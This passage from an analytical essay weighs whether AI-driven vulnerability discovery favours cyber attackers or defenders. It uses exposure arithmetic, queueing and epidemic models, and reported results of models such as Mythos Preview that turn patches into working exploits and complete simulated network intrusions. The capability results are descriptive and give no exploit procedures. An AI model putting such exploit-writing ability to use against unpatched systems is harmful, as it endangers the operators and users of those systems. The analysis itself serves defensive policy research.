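| Half a day after release | 2 days | 84% | 2.4 |
| 18.5 days before release | 14 days | 100% | 38.7 |
| 18.5 days before release | 2 days | 100% | 21.4 |
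| 6.5 days before release | 2 days | 100% | 9.4 |

In the first two rows, the faster exploit roughly doubles exposure, from about 10 to 20 machine-days. Operators could cancel this out by updating about twice as fast, so that the number of unpatched machines halves every 7.3 days instead of every 14. If it halved every two days, exposure would fall to about 2.4 machine-days. Faster exploits therefore need not leave defenders worse off if operators can install fixes much faster.

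The last three rows describe a flaw whose fix is visible in public source code before users can install it. The 18.5 days are Firefox's median delay of 19 days minus the half day it takes to develop an exploit. Even if the number of unpatched machines halved every two days after release, exposure would be 21.4 machine-days, because only the maintainer, not operators, can shorten the wait before release. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. With a wait of seven days instead of 19, exposure would fall to 9.4 machine-days.

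Faster exploitation also helps attackers more where exploits used to arrive very late. WannaCry came 59 days after the fix. If the number of unpatched machines halves every 14 days, an exploit that late leaves only 1.1 machine-days of exposure, while one that arrives after half a day leaves 18 times as much. For a flaw that nobody would previously have bothered to exploit, exposure rises from zero. AI could therefore do more harm by increasing the number of flaws with working exploits than by speeding up exploits that experts would have written anyway.

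The halving times in the table are optimistic for much of the software in use. Lbath and colleagues cite 27 days for silent updates to reach half of the machines and 41 days for manual ones. At those rates, an exploit ready after half a day would produce about 38 and 59 machine-days of exposure, respectively. Updating usually slows down because the last machines to update are often neglected or difficult to change, so the formula probably underestimates the exposure that remains after several months. The formula measures opportunities for attack, and attackers may use only a few of them.

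### Defensive uses of the same ability

Defenders can also turn fixes into proofs of concept and exploits. Fasano and colleagues say that GLM 5.3's abilities could help people who secure their own systems. Xiao and colleagues write that Anthropic is looking for ways to use language models against n-day attacks, but they give no results. Defenders could use this ability mainly to check that fixes work, decide which to install first and detect attacks on machines that lack them.

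Checking fixes would be useful because some are incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the flaw. A maintainer who has a working exploit can run it on the repaired program before release. The fix has failed if the exploit still works, but even if it doesn't, the underlying mistake may remain and a slightly different exploit might reach it.

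This check doesn't remove the main cause of delay for operators. A hospital that waits to update a computer is usually worried that the new version will break its other software, and running an exploit doesn't test for that. AI could help by running ordinary compatibility tests, but that is a different ability from writing exploits.

Ranking fixes could save operators more time, since they cannot install them all at once. Microsoft already rates how likely each flaw is to be exploited, but Xiao and colleagues found that its ratings, which were designed around human researchers, are a poor guide to which flaws models can exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 kernel flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14, and a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. A vendor or operator could instead have a model try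 to exploit the flaw behind each new fix, so that operators can first install the fixes for flaws it manages to exploit.

Using a model to rank fixes by exploitability works only if the defender's model is at least as good as the attacker's. An operator who had tested the 21 Windows fixes with Opus 4.8 would have found no full exploits and might have postponed them all, including the eight whose flaws Mythos Preview could exploit. Ranking also becomes less useful as models improve, because fewer fixes are safe to postpone. When attackers could exploit the flaws behind one fix in twenty, a perfect ranking would have let operators postpone the other nineteen. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview wrote exploits for roughly four in ten.

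Defenders can also use an exploit to write detection rules, which let security software recognise and block an attack before the fix is installed. A security firm could start as soon as a fix appears in public source code, as an attacker would. But the rule must also recognise variations of the exploit, and publishing the rule gives attackers another clue to the flaw. Many older devices cannot run security software. The evidence on AI-assisted detection is also limited. Lbath and colleagues cite a vendor's report that 80% of its system's alerts were correct over 120 days, but also a test in which AI missed at least 40% of the alerts that came from real attacks.

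Organisations might also use AI to write fixes themselves. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a future in which organisations find and repair flaws in other companies' products without waiting for the vendor. An AI agent already does a more limited version of this for Linux, adapting published fixes to older versions of the kernel. Lbath and colleagues report that the kernel's maintainers accepted every adapted fix the agent's developers submitted. This could help people who cannot move to the newest version, but somebody still has to test and install the result on each machine.

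All these uses leave defenders with more work per flaw than attackers, because each operator still has to install the fix separately. Defenders can do as little work as attackers only when updates are automatic and reliable enough for operators to accept them without running their own tests.

Ament and colleagues recommend that software owners keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, which can remove part of the attacker's advantage. They also suggest not repairing several flaws at the same time if an attacker could combine them. For Firefox, keeping fixes private until release would remove the 18.5 days in the table, though it would be awkward for an open-source project whose contributors work in public. Secrecy would not help after release, because Anthropic's Windows experiment shows that a model can find the flaw by comparing the finished programs from before and after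 the fix.

Xiao and colleagues expect industrial control systems, medical devices and household equipment to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper, because many can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods or by the manufacturer. Government guidance recommends isolating equipment that cannot receive updates, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurements of how well this works.

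## The case that automated discovery helps attackers as well

Mozilla can search its own code, repair the flaws it finds and send the repairs to most users automatically. Many organisations can do none of this. They run old software, employ few security staff and install fixes late. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them trailing-edge organisations. Most have so far escaped serious attacks, mainly, Murphy and Stone think, because skilled attackers are scarce and spend their time on more profitable targets.

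AI reduces the labour each attack takes, which makes more targets worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5% chance of earning $20,000, so it is worth $1,000 on average. If it takes $2,000 of a specialist's time, the attacker would lose money on average. If AI cuts that to $200, the attack becomes profitable and the firm becomes a target, even though its security is no worse than before.

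Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that rising investment eventually favours defence, but they assume that both sides invest more. Murphy and Stone reply that trailing-edge organisations often don't. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, attackers' investment (A) then rises while defenders' investment (D) stays the same, so attackers gain however good the available defensive tools are. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that these organisations benefit when their suppliers use AI to repair products, but the organisations benefit only once they install the repairs.

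### Attackers need only one flaw

Defenders have to find every flaw, because an attacker can use any one they miss. Lohn illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the defender's much better AI closes a million possible ways in, while the attacker's AI finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is not among the million, the attacker has a way in. If both sides draw at random from the same pool, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − d^k, where d is the share of the pool that defenders have closed and k is the number of ways in that the attacker finds. Defenders would then have to close about 99.93% of the pool to have an even chance of stopping all thousand. But the draws may not be random, and Lohn adds that a better AI might find everything a weaker one does, which would leave the attacker with nothing.

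One flaw is also rarely enough for a complete attack. An intruder may have to get past a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and send data out without raising suspicion. A mistake at any stage can expose the attack. The scholar Rebecca Slayton, discussed in a 2017 post in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "defense"*, argues that this extra work offsets some of the attacker's advantage.

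Lohn therefore applies the argument to whole campaigns: attackers can fail many times and need to succeed only once. How much this helps them depends on what a failure costs. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that with probability q the defender catches the attacker and shuts them out for good. Otherwise the attacker can try again. The chance of eventually succeeding is

P = p / (p + q)

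Suppose each attempt to break into a company has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9% chance of getting the attacker caught. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens has a 10% chance of getting in, however little effort each attempt takes. Persistence guarantees success only if nobody is watching and the attacker can't be caught. However, an attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can move on to the next one. Against ten companies with these defences, the chance of getting into at least one is 65%, if being caught by one doesn't alert the others. Making attempts easier to carry out therefore helps opportunistic criminals more than a spy with a single, closely watched target.

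Some systems have so few layers of defence that one flaw can be enough for a complete attack. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a flaw made public in 2014 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. Attackers had few other defences to overcome because websites let users connect directly to servers that also held other people's data.

AI may also weaken layered defences. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a 2026 briefing from the think tank IAPS, describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had models attack a simulated corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Simulated networks like this usually have no active defences, so there was probably almost no chance of an attack being detected or blocked.

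The argument that an attacker needs only one flaw therefore holds for exposed services and for attackers who can choose among many poorly monitored targets. It is much weaker where an attack needs several flaws and defenders are likely to notice a failed attempt.

### Each repair reveals a flaw

Every flaw that defenders find and fix becomes an n-day, so more discovery gives attackers more fixes to turn into exploits. IAPS is most worried about flaws like the one in the widely used software component Log4j that put millions of systems at risk in 2021. It argues that doubling or tripling the number of such flaws discovered would overwhelm the people who have to install the fixes.

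Information about a flaw can leak even before a fix exists. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about, before the public patch was available. The programmer Simon Willison commented that discovery this fast appears incompatible with open-source projects' practice of keeping new flaws secret until a fix is ready.

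Whether a repair does more good than harm depends on how likely attackers were to find the flaw anyway. Suppose that attackers exploit every fix within half a day and that the number of unpatched machines halves every 14 days. As calculated earlier, publishing the fix then causes 19.7 machine-days of exposure per machine. If the owner instead leaves the flaw alone, attackers may find it, with probability r. Suppose they then use it secretly for 312 days, the average in Bilge and Dumitras's sample, and that about 20 more machine-days pass while users install the eventual fix. The expected exposure is

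332 × r machine-days per machine

Repairing the flaw is better if r is above 19.7/332, or about 6%. At RAND's estimated rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, r would pass that threshold in little more than a year if everyone who rediscovered the flaw were an attacker. AI search makes rediscovery more likely, which strengthens the case for repair.

The 6% threshold also assumes that attackers exploit the flaw behind every fix. According to IAPS, they exploited only about 1% of the more than 48,000 flaws added to the public catalogue in 2025. At that rate, the threshold falls to 0.06%. But the calculation treats all exposure as equally harmful, although attackers have typically used secret flaws against a few targets and public ones against many.

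Discovering and publishing a flaw can protect people who update their software, but a machine that never receives the fix can only become less safe, unless attackers already knew about the flaw.

Some operators fall into the second group without knowing it. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax installed a fix for Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, within days of its announcement, but missed one old application. Two months later, attackers got in through that application and took records on about 148 million Americans. Murphy and Stone suggest that AI could now prevent such oversights by keeping an up-to-date inventory of a company's software, though each company would have to adapt the tool to its own systems.

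Software owners can reduce the harm in two ways. They can find flaws before release, as Google's AI did in 2024 with a flaw in the database program SQLite. They can also put many fixes into one update, so that operators have no more updates to install than before. But combining fixes doesn't help anyone who skips the update, and it gives attackers more flaws to choose from.

### One flaw can lead to others

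Flaws often occur in clusters, because programmers repeat the same mistake or use the same unsafe design throughout a program. Murphy and Stone expect attackers to use AI to find several flaws of the same kind and build an exploit for each, so that they can switch to another if the owner fixes one.

Their example is SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing software. In July 2025 Microsoft announced a patch for a flaw that it didn't believe anyone had exploited. Days later, Chinese state hackers began exploiting a similar flaw that had no patch. This shows that a fix can leave a closely related flaw open, but not that the attackers had been holding the second flaw in reserve or that AI found it.

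IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026) reports a warning by Microsoft's David Weston that AI is ending the scarcity of critical flaws and making advanced attacks cheaper and more common.

But flaws of the same kind are of little use to an attacker as backups, because a defender who finds one knows where to look for the rest. A maintainer can ask a model to search the whole program for the same mistake before publishing the first fix. Weston recommends going further and removing whole classes of flaws, for example by using programming languages that prevent common memory errors. Mozilla's change to Firefox's shared objects had a similar aim.

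Attackers benefit most from clusters of related flaws when maintainers fix only the reported one. Unrelated flaws are safer for an attacker to keep in reserve, but the attacker must search for each one separately.

### Software that nobody can fix

Heartbleed had a simple fix, and users of web servers and browsers could install it quickly. But OpenSSL was also built into products such as industrial control systems and network firewalls. Owners of these products had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its software, which took weeks, according to Murphy and Stone. Products whose manufacturers had gone out of business never received the fix.

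According to Digital Today, a Korean news outlet, Schneier sorts flaws by how easy they are to find, confirm and patch. Cloud applications favour defenders because their owners can quickly fix even flaws that are hard to find. Household devices and industrial equipment often have flaws that are easy to find but hard or impossible to patch. Better discovery helps attackers break into these products and does little for their owners beyond warning them.

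The first defenders to get Mythos Preview were mostly in a better position. IAPS notes that the known participants in Project Glasswing were mainly large technology companies, and that major industrial equipment makers such as Siemens and Rockwell did not appear to be included. Anthropic had not published the full list, so some of these equipment makers may have taken part.

An attacker who knows a specialised field well could help a model find flaws in that field's software, even though the model's unfamiliarity with the software may give it some protection. Bruce Schneier and David Lie write in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that language models work best on software like the code they learned from, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. They expect Mythos Preview to do worse on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. They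 want specialists in these fields to have access to the model too, so that they can look for flaws before attackers do.

A company also has an advantage with code it writes for its own use, because outsiders usually have no copy to search for flaws. Schneier makes this point about programs that AI writes for a single customer. The advantage is lost if someone steals the code, and Murphy and Stone note that the hacking group Midnight Blizzard has broken into private code repositories.

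Owners of unfixable software can still disconnect it, replace it or put a filter in front of it. Schneier imagines AI systems that inspect incoming data and block attacks before they reach the vulnerable program. New discoveries may also add less danger than they seem to, because attackers don't need a new flaw to attack an abandoned device that already has several public ones. Discovery adds the most risk for old products that few people have examined, perhaps because they are rare or run only in factories.

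Even with these replies, unfixable software is the clearest case in which automated discovery helps attackers more than defenders, because the benefit to defenders depends on repairing the flaws that are found.

### Searching a chosen target on demand

Governments have traditionally bought or found zero-days and kept them for later use. Wider discovery makes this harder, because a stored flaw becomes worthless once someone else reports it and users install the fix. At the rediscovery rate RAND estimated, a stockpile would take about 12 years to lose half its flaws. If the rate rose to 90% a year, it would take less than four months. Both figures assume that whoever rediscovers a flaw reports it and that the software's owner fixes it promptly.

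IAPS accepts that individual zero-days may lose value but argues that countries with large computing budgets could adapt by training specialised AI systems and searching a target's software when they need access. In their 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Schneier similarly suggest that attackers could look for flaws during an operation instead of months ahead.

Automated discovery would let an attacker concentrate on one organisation's mix of software, including components that few others use. Murphy and Stone describe flaws that become dangerous only when several open-source libraries work together, for instance when one library breaks another's assumption. Maintainers usually test each library separately, so no maintainer is responsible for finding these flaws. An attacker with enough computing power could look for them across everything the target runs.

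The attacker still needs a copy of the software. Lohn points out that anyone can search open-source code on their own computers without alerting the target. Searching private code inside the target's network is riskier, because running a large model there or sending out a gigabyte of code could reveal the intrusion. A defender can scan the same code openly, on whatever hardware they can afford.

More computing power improves results. IAPS reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59% in the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. But these tests measured progress through a network, and IAPS cites no case of a state finding new flaws on demand. The argument is plausible for rare software that its owner has not searched. It is weaker for widely used software whose owner runs similar models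 continuously, because the attacker would have to find a flaw that those searches had missed.

### Selling a flaw instead of reporting it

Someone who finds a serious flaw in open-source software may earn nothing by reporting it, since many projects cannot afford rewards. IAPS argues that finders can make more by selling the flaw to brokers, criminals or governments. It also notes that Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so independent researchers had little reason to spend thousands of dollars searching for bugs they would report for free.

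IAPS gives no prices to support this, and AI could raise or lower them. A buyer who wants a secret flaw will pay less if others are likely to find it soon. Schneier expects that once AI has removed the obvious flaws, the remaining ones will become more valuable. Prices could therefore fall for flaws that any good model can find and rise for those that few can find. Finders with unusual skill or a better model would then have more reason to sell, while most others would have less.

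People who find flaws are still reporting them. The third-party records that Lbath and colleagues counted still grew in 2026, although nobody can count private sales. Cheaper models also let maintainers search for flaws without relying on outsiders. For maintainers who cannot afford to, IAPS recommends public funding and points to a German programme that pays both the people who find flaws in open-source software and the maintainers who fix them. Finders do have an incentive to sell flaws privately, but there is no good evidence that AI has strengthened it overall.

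### Why Schneier appears on both sides

In the 2025 essay, Adkins, Evron and Schneier wrote that the balance had long favoured attackers and that AI threatened to "tip the scales completely". They also described how defenders might catch up. Researchers would adopt the new tools first, and companies would then make searching for flaws routine and build it into software development. They call all of this speculation.

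This is compatible with Schneier's more optimistic writing, because he separates the near term from the long term. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (May 2026) predicts a more dangerous period in the near term, when attackers use new flaws and many systems stay unpatched. In the long term, he expects AI to write more secure software, which would give defenders the advantage.

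Schneier has long believed that attackers benefit first from new technology. In a 2013 essay, listed in Schneier on Security's *Essays in the Category "Theory of Security"*, he explains that they adapt faster than institutions and are not held back by bureaucracy or law. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts that attackers will have a temporary opportunity while defenders are slow to adopt AI. It expects the largest organisations to gain most from automated defence, because they have the most data to train it on.

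Schneier has been less consistent about who has the easier task today. His April 2026 Schneier on Security post, *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, says that AI can find and fix a flaw more easily than it can find and exploit one, though he expected this advantage to shrink. The May essay says that exploiting is easier than fixing. He may partly be using "fixing" in different senses. The April post compares two tasks for a model, while the May essay makes its claim just after pointing out that many systems cannot be patched or don't get patched.

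Schneier has also become more cautious about the outcome. In June, *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) said it was "unclear who will win" the arms race. *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026), a November essay based on an August speech, says AI systems are improving "scarily fast" at finding and exploiting flaws, largely on their own.

Murphy and Stone also expect the advantage to shift toward defenders in the long run, as AI reviews more code before release. But they point out that most of the code in use has already been written, and in 2025 they found that models were much worse at reworking old code than writing new code. How long attackers keep their advantage therefore depends partly on how soon organisations repair or replace the software they already have.

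## The case that repair capacity decides the outcome

Some researchers think the difference between zero-days and n-days matters less than how fast maintainers write fixes and operators install them, because either kind of flaw stays dangerous until the fix is installed. If maintainers and operators can't keep up, AI discovery leaves a growing number of unrepaired flaws that attackers can find with the same tools.

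### Counting fixes instead of findings

In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) make this argument in economic terms. "Bugonomics" is their word for the costs and incentives of finding, proving and fixing flaws. They argue that AI has made suspected flaws cheap to find, so the scarce resource is now the time of the people who check reports, review patches and release new versions. For open-source projects, they would measure accepted fixes per maintainer-hour instead of candidate flaws per dollar.

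A tool that finds more candidate flaws per dollar can still yield fewer fixes per maintainer-hour. Suppose tool A reports 1,000 candidates for $1,000, of which 50 are real flaws. Maintainers need an hour to check each candidate and four hours to fix each real flaw, so they spend 1,200 hours on 50 fixes. Tool B reports 100 candidates for $5,000, but 60 are real and each comes with a test and a draft patch. Checking a candidate takes half an hour and fixing a flaw takes two hours, so maintainers spend 170 hours on 60 fixes. Tool A finds 50 times as many candidates per dollar, but tool B yields more than eight times as many fixes per maintainer-hour.

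Pesoli and colleagues write the full cost as

Cost per accepted fix = (searching + checking + preparing the patch + review and release) / (number of reports × share that are genuine)

AI has mainly reduced the first term. The best public example is again Firefox, where Anthropic's first search produced 112 reports and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Some of the other 90 may have described real bugs that did not affect security. If an expert takes half an hour to two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 costs $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. Anthropic did not publish the cost of the search, but if it was $5,000 to $20,000, searching cost $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability. Checking could therefore cost as much as searching or more, although the hours and the search budget are assumptions.

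Nobody has yet calculated accepted fixes per maintainer-hour for a real project, because projects don't publish the hours. The measure also counts every fix equally, so a maintainer could improve the score by fixing twenty trivial flaws and leaving one dangerous flaw that needs a week's work.

Pesoli and colleagues want the companies that depend on open-source software to search it for flaws at their own expense, confirm what they find, and send maintainers a tested patch with each report. Maintainers would then have to do only the work that nobody else can do.

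### A queue of unrepaired flaws

The simplest model of repair is a queue. Let *a* be the number of genuine reports that arrive each week and *c* the number a team can fix. Then

Next week's backlog = this week's backlog + a − c

and the backlog can't fall below zero. A team that fixes 10 reports a week keeps up when 8 arrive. When 12 arrive, the backlog grows by 2 a week and reaches 104 after a year. A new report then waits more than ten weeks before anyone starts on it.

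Spare capacity, c − a, also determines how long it takes to clear the backlog from a surge. Suppose an AI search of old code produces 1,000 reports at once, and arrivals then return to 8 a week. With 2 fixes a week to spare, the team needs 500 weeks, or nearly ten years, to clear them. If it doubles its capacity to 20 fixes a week, it has 12 to spare and needs 83 weeks.

Delays can grow even when a team has enough capacity on average. In the standard queueing model, where arrivals and repair times vary at random, the average time from a report's arrival to its fix is 1/(c − a) weeks, where c is the average number of reports the team can fix per week and a is the average number that arrive. If a team can fix 10 reports a week, the average time is half a week when 8 arrive per week, two weeks when 9.5 arrive and ten weeks when 9.9 arrive.

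These calculations treat all flaws alike and assume that the team fixes them in the order they arrive. If only 3 of the 12 weekly reports are serious, the team can fix those promptly and let the rest accumulate. Attackers exploit few published flaws, so a long backlog might do little harm if maintainers could tell which flaws attackers will use. A large number of reports makes that judgment harder because somebody has to read them all first.

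Researchers have begun to measure repair capacity in real organisations. In *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026) inferred it from the dates on which problems were opened and closed. They tested the method on security tickets at a large logistics company and compared their estimates with its staffing records. The estimated number of staff was within 8% of the true number in all three periods. The estimate of how many tickets the staff closed per day was less reliable, and in one period it was 39% too high.

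Etcibasi and colleagues' data also show that capacity depends on more than the number of people. Between 2019 and early 2025, the company always had between 103 and 120 people working on tickets, but the number they closed fell from about 33 a day to about 15. In open-source projects that use OSS-Fuzz, the model implies that capacity varied almost ninefold while the number of active maintainers hardly changed, though the researchers had no staffing records to check this. Many of the company's tickets were alerts or other incidents, and neither dataset covers attacks.

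The timing of a team's repairs may matter as much as how many it can do. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) used records of 4,410 flaws from OSS-Fuzz to simulate an algorithm that varies repair effort over time. It reduced the average number of open flaws by more than 90% compared with existing practice, on the same total budget. The simulation assumes that projects can save effort in quiet periods and use it in busy ones, which is difficult for volunteers.

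### Finding more flaws, writing patches and installing them

The plain queue takes the arrival rate as given. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model how it changes as a search goes on:

R = C × t^(−α)

R is the number of flaws found per week after t weeks, C is the initial rate, and α describes how quickly the remaining flaws become harder to find. The total number found approaches a limit if α is above 1 and keeps growing without limit if α is below 1.

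They estimated the values from older studies. For people in programmes that pay for bug reports, C is about 6 and α about 0.4. For a simple kind of fuzzing, C is about 85.5 and α is between 2 and 4. They compared these with two imagined AI systems, one that works ten times as fast as people and one that is more creative and so keeps finding unusual flaws. Their formula gives the following totals, counted from the end of the first week and using α = 3 for fuzzing.

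| Searcher | C | α | Found after 1 year | Found after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fuzzing | 85.5 | 3 | 43 | 43 |
| People | 6 | 0.4 | 97 | 416 |
| AI, ten times as fast | 60 | 0.4 | 970 | 4,162 |
| AI, more creative | 6 | 0.04 | 271 | 2,525 |

Lohn and Jackson worry most about creative systems for finding flaws. A fast system with limited creativity can find most of the flaws it is able to find before the software is released, which leaves little for attackers to discover with the same tool. Because a creative system keeps finding flaws in software that people already use, Lohn and Jackson conclude that better discovery could help attackers more than defenders.

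This conclusion depends on repair capacity. A team that fixes 10 flaws a week would always keep up with the creative system in the table, which never finds more than 6 a week. The fast system finds more than 10 a week for the first 88 weeks, leaving the team with a backlog of about 500 that doesn't clear until the sixth year.

The prediction that discoveries never stop depends on α staying below 1, which would require an unlimited supply of flaws. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that the real supply is finite, but in 2022 they saw no sign that people were close to exhausting it. Their values describe people and fuzzers, so we can't tell from them which row of the table today's AI models resemble.

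Their second model covers the race between patches and exploits after a flaw becomes public. The share of machines that an attacker can exploit on day t is

X(t) = U(t) × G(t)

U(t) is the share of machines that still lack the patch, and G(t) is the probability that somebody has written an exploit. From earlier studies they estimate that half of the machines install a patch within about 100 days of its release. When the patch is ready on the day of disclosure, this gives U(t) = 2^(−t/100). From dates in a public database of exploits they estimate

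G(t) = 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t)

In their data, 78% of patches existed before disclosure. Of the others, the share that developers had written within t days was

W(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57)

so half were ready within about ten days. For these late patches, installation can start only once the patch exists. The share of exploitable machines then peaks at 41% after 55 days. If AI wrote every patch instantly, the formula puts the peak at 36% after 45 days, which is only a small improvement.

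Faster installation makes much more difference. The table uses the same formulas for a flaw whose patch is ready at disclosure.

| Change | Peak share exploitable | Share exploitable after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36%, on day 45 | 32% |
| Exploits are instant | 100%, on day 0 | 54% |
| Installation is five times as fast | 21%, on day 10 | 3% |
| Both | 100%, on day 0 | 4% |

If patches are installed five times faster, far fewer machines remain exploitable after 90 days than under the original values, even when exploits are instant. This agrees with the earlier calculation of exposure.

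Writing patches faster matters little here because the model starts at disclosure, when most patches already exist. It leaves out the time a private report waits for the maintainer, where Pesoli and colleagues see the bottleneck. If AI reports overwhelm maintainers, more disclosure deadlines will pass before a patch is ready, and writing patches faster will matter more. The model also assumes that attackers use an exploit everywhere as soon as it exists, and that flaws that are quick to exploit are no quicker to patch than others. All its values come from data on human work from before capable AI. Half the machines take 100 days to update in the model, much longer than the 27 to 41 days that Lbath and colleagues cite.

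### How a backlog can spread damage

Attackers who break into one computer often use it to reach others. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, combines a repair queue with a model of this spread. If AI multiplies the number of valid findings by *k*, the backlog stays under control only while

k × a < c

where *a* is now the number of valid findings per week without AI. Faghani calculates it from the size of the system, the effort and coverage of the search, the number of undiscovered flaws and the share of findings that are valid. A team that fixes 10 flaws a week and receives 8 without AI can tolerate a k of up to 1.25.

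This limit applies only in the short run. As a search uses up old flaws, the number of new findings falls toward the rate at which programmers introduce new flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, programmers add 5 a week, and people find 0.8% of the remaining flaws each week. An AI tool that quadruples this rate raises the initial number of findings from 8 a week to 32. A team that fixes 10 a week would have a backlog of about 420 after a year, but new findings would then fall below 10 a week, and the team would catch up after a little more than three years. If programmers instead added 12 flaws a week, the team would never catch up, no matter how slow the search was. In the long run, the backlog depends on how many flaws programmers add and how many the team can fix.

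For the spread, Faghani adapts a model of epidemics. If all systems are alike, an intrusion dies out when

m × w × (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−0.55B)) < 1

Here m is the number of other systems each system connects to. The strength of a connection, w, is the expected number of times an intrusion would cross it to a fully vulnerable system before defenders isolate the source. Network barriers remove a share s of that strength, and B is the backlog of unrepaired flaws on each system. The number 0.55 sets how quickly a backlog makes a system vulnerable. In the general version, where systems differ, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of connections replaces the product.

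With ten connections of strength 0.2 and no barriers, the left side is 0.85 when each system has one unrepaired flaw, so the intrusion dies out. With two flaws per system it is 1.33, and the intrusion spreads. Adding barriers that remove 60% of each connection's strength reduces the two-flaw value to 0.53, so the intrusion dies out.

Faghani simulated a network of 260 systems in which a few hubs had many connections and AI multiplied discovery by eight. Doubling repair capacity reduced the risk score, which weights compromised systems by their importance, to 0.66. Cutting the strength of connections by 60% reduced it only to 0.83, and doing both reduced it to 0.62. These results show the reverse of what Faghani claims in the abstract, which is that barriers between systems can work better than faster repair in such networks.

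Faghani chose the parameters for illustration and calls the results qualitative. The finding that faster discovery raises risk follows largely from the model's assumption that a flaw does no harm until somebody finds it and adds it to the backlog. Real attackers find flaws that defenders don't know about, and a model that included this could show a benefit from discovery. Faghani's model can still show how much harm a backlog does once it exists.

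### Speeding up both sides

In an example from Yun and colleagues, AI speeds up attack and defence equally, quadrupling the rates at which flaws appear, attackers exploit them and defenders patch them. The average backlog stays the same, but successful exploits per week also quadruple. If the patching rate stays the same while the other two rates rise, exploits per week increase more than sixfold.

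The first result is less alarming than it sounds, because four times as many flaws appear each week and attackers exploit the same share of them. If AI only finds a fixed stock of flaws sooner, the higher rate lasts a quarter as long and the total number of exploits stays the same.

The second result depends on the strong assumption that a flaw leaves the queue only when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it, so attackers eventually exploit every flaw that defenders don't patch. In practice, attackers ignore most flaws. Yun and colleagues took the timing of discovery and repair in their broader model from OSS-Fuzz records, but the attack rates in this example are invented.

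Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, reach a more dramatic conclusion. In their model, attackers who are using a flaw attract others, so the number of attackers can grow until defenders patch it. Let *j* be the rate at which each attacker attracts another, and *x* the rate at which each attacker exploits the flaw and then leaves. The number of attackers grows at the rate

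g = j − x

Defenders find each flaw at the rate *f* and then put it in a repair queue. In this queue, *c* is the repair capacity and *a* the rate at which new flaws appear. The effective patching rate is therefore the spare capacity, c − a. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

g < f and g < c − a

In their example, doubling the capabilities of both sides breaks the first condition. The first two rows below are theirs, and the other two apply their formula to different versions of "equal" acceleration.

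| What doubles | Attacker growth, g | Discovery, f | Effective patching, c − a | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Attracting attackers, discovery and repair | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Infinite |
| The same, and the rate at which attackers exploit and leave | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| Everything, including the appearance of new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

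In the second row, attackers arrive twice as fast but leave no faster, so their growth rate rises by a factor of 3.7 while discovery only doubles. If attackers also work and leave twice as fast, expected exploits fall to about a fifth of the original number. If every rate doubles, expected exploits don't change. So whether equal acceleration leads to more exploits depends on which rates AI changes, and nobody has measured that. Cosandal and colleagues chose all the values for illustration.

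The infinite average also requires an unlimited supply of attackers. Each flaw is exploited only a finite number of times, but a few go unpatched for so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average has no limit. In a second version of the model, where attackers gradually lose interest, the average is always finite.

The infinite result also depends on how repair times are distributed. Cosandal and colleagues assume that very long repairs are extremely rare, but Yun and colleagues found them fairly common in the OSS-Fuzz data. If repair times follow the distribution Yun and colleagues fitted, any growth in the number of attackers would make the average infinite, however fast defenders were overall. The condition is therefore not usable as a safety threshold.

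The slower of the two defensive steps, discovery and repair, sets the limit. In the unaccelerated example that step is repair, but after the doubling it is discovery. If a defender can split a fixed budget between them, and a unit of either costs the same, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate. This counts against the claim that repair capacity alone decides the outcome, because a team that can fix far more flaws than it finds would do better to search harder.

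### Patches written by AI

AI can write and check patches too. If it did this as well as it finds flaws, repair capacity would grow along with the number of reports. According to Lbath and colleagues, AI agents could repair real flaws without human help just four months after they could first find them unaided.

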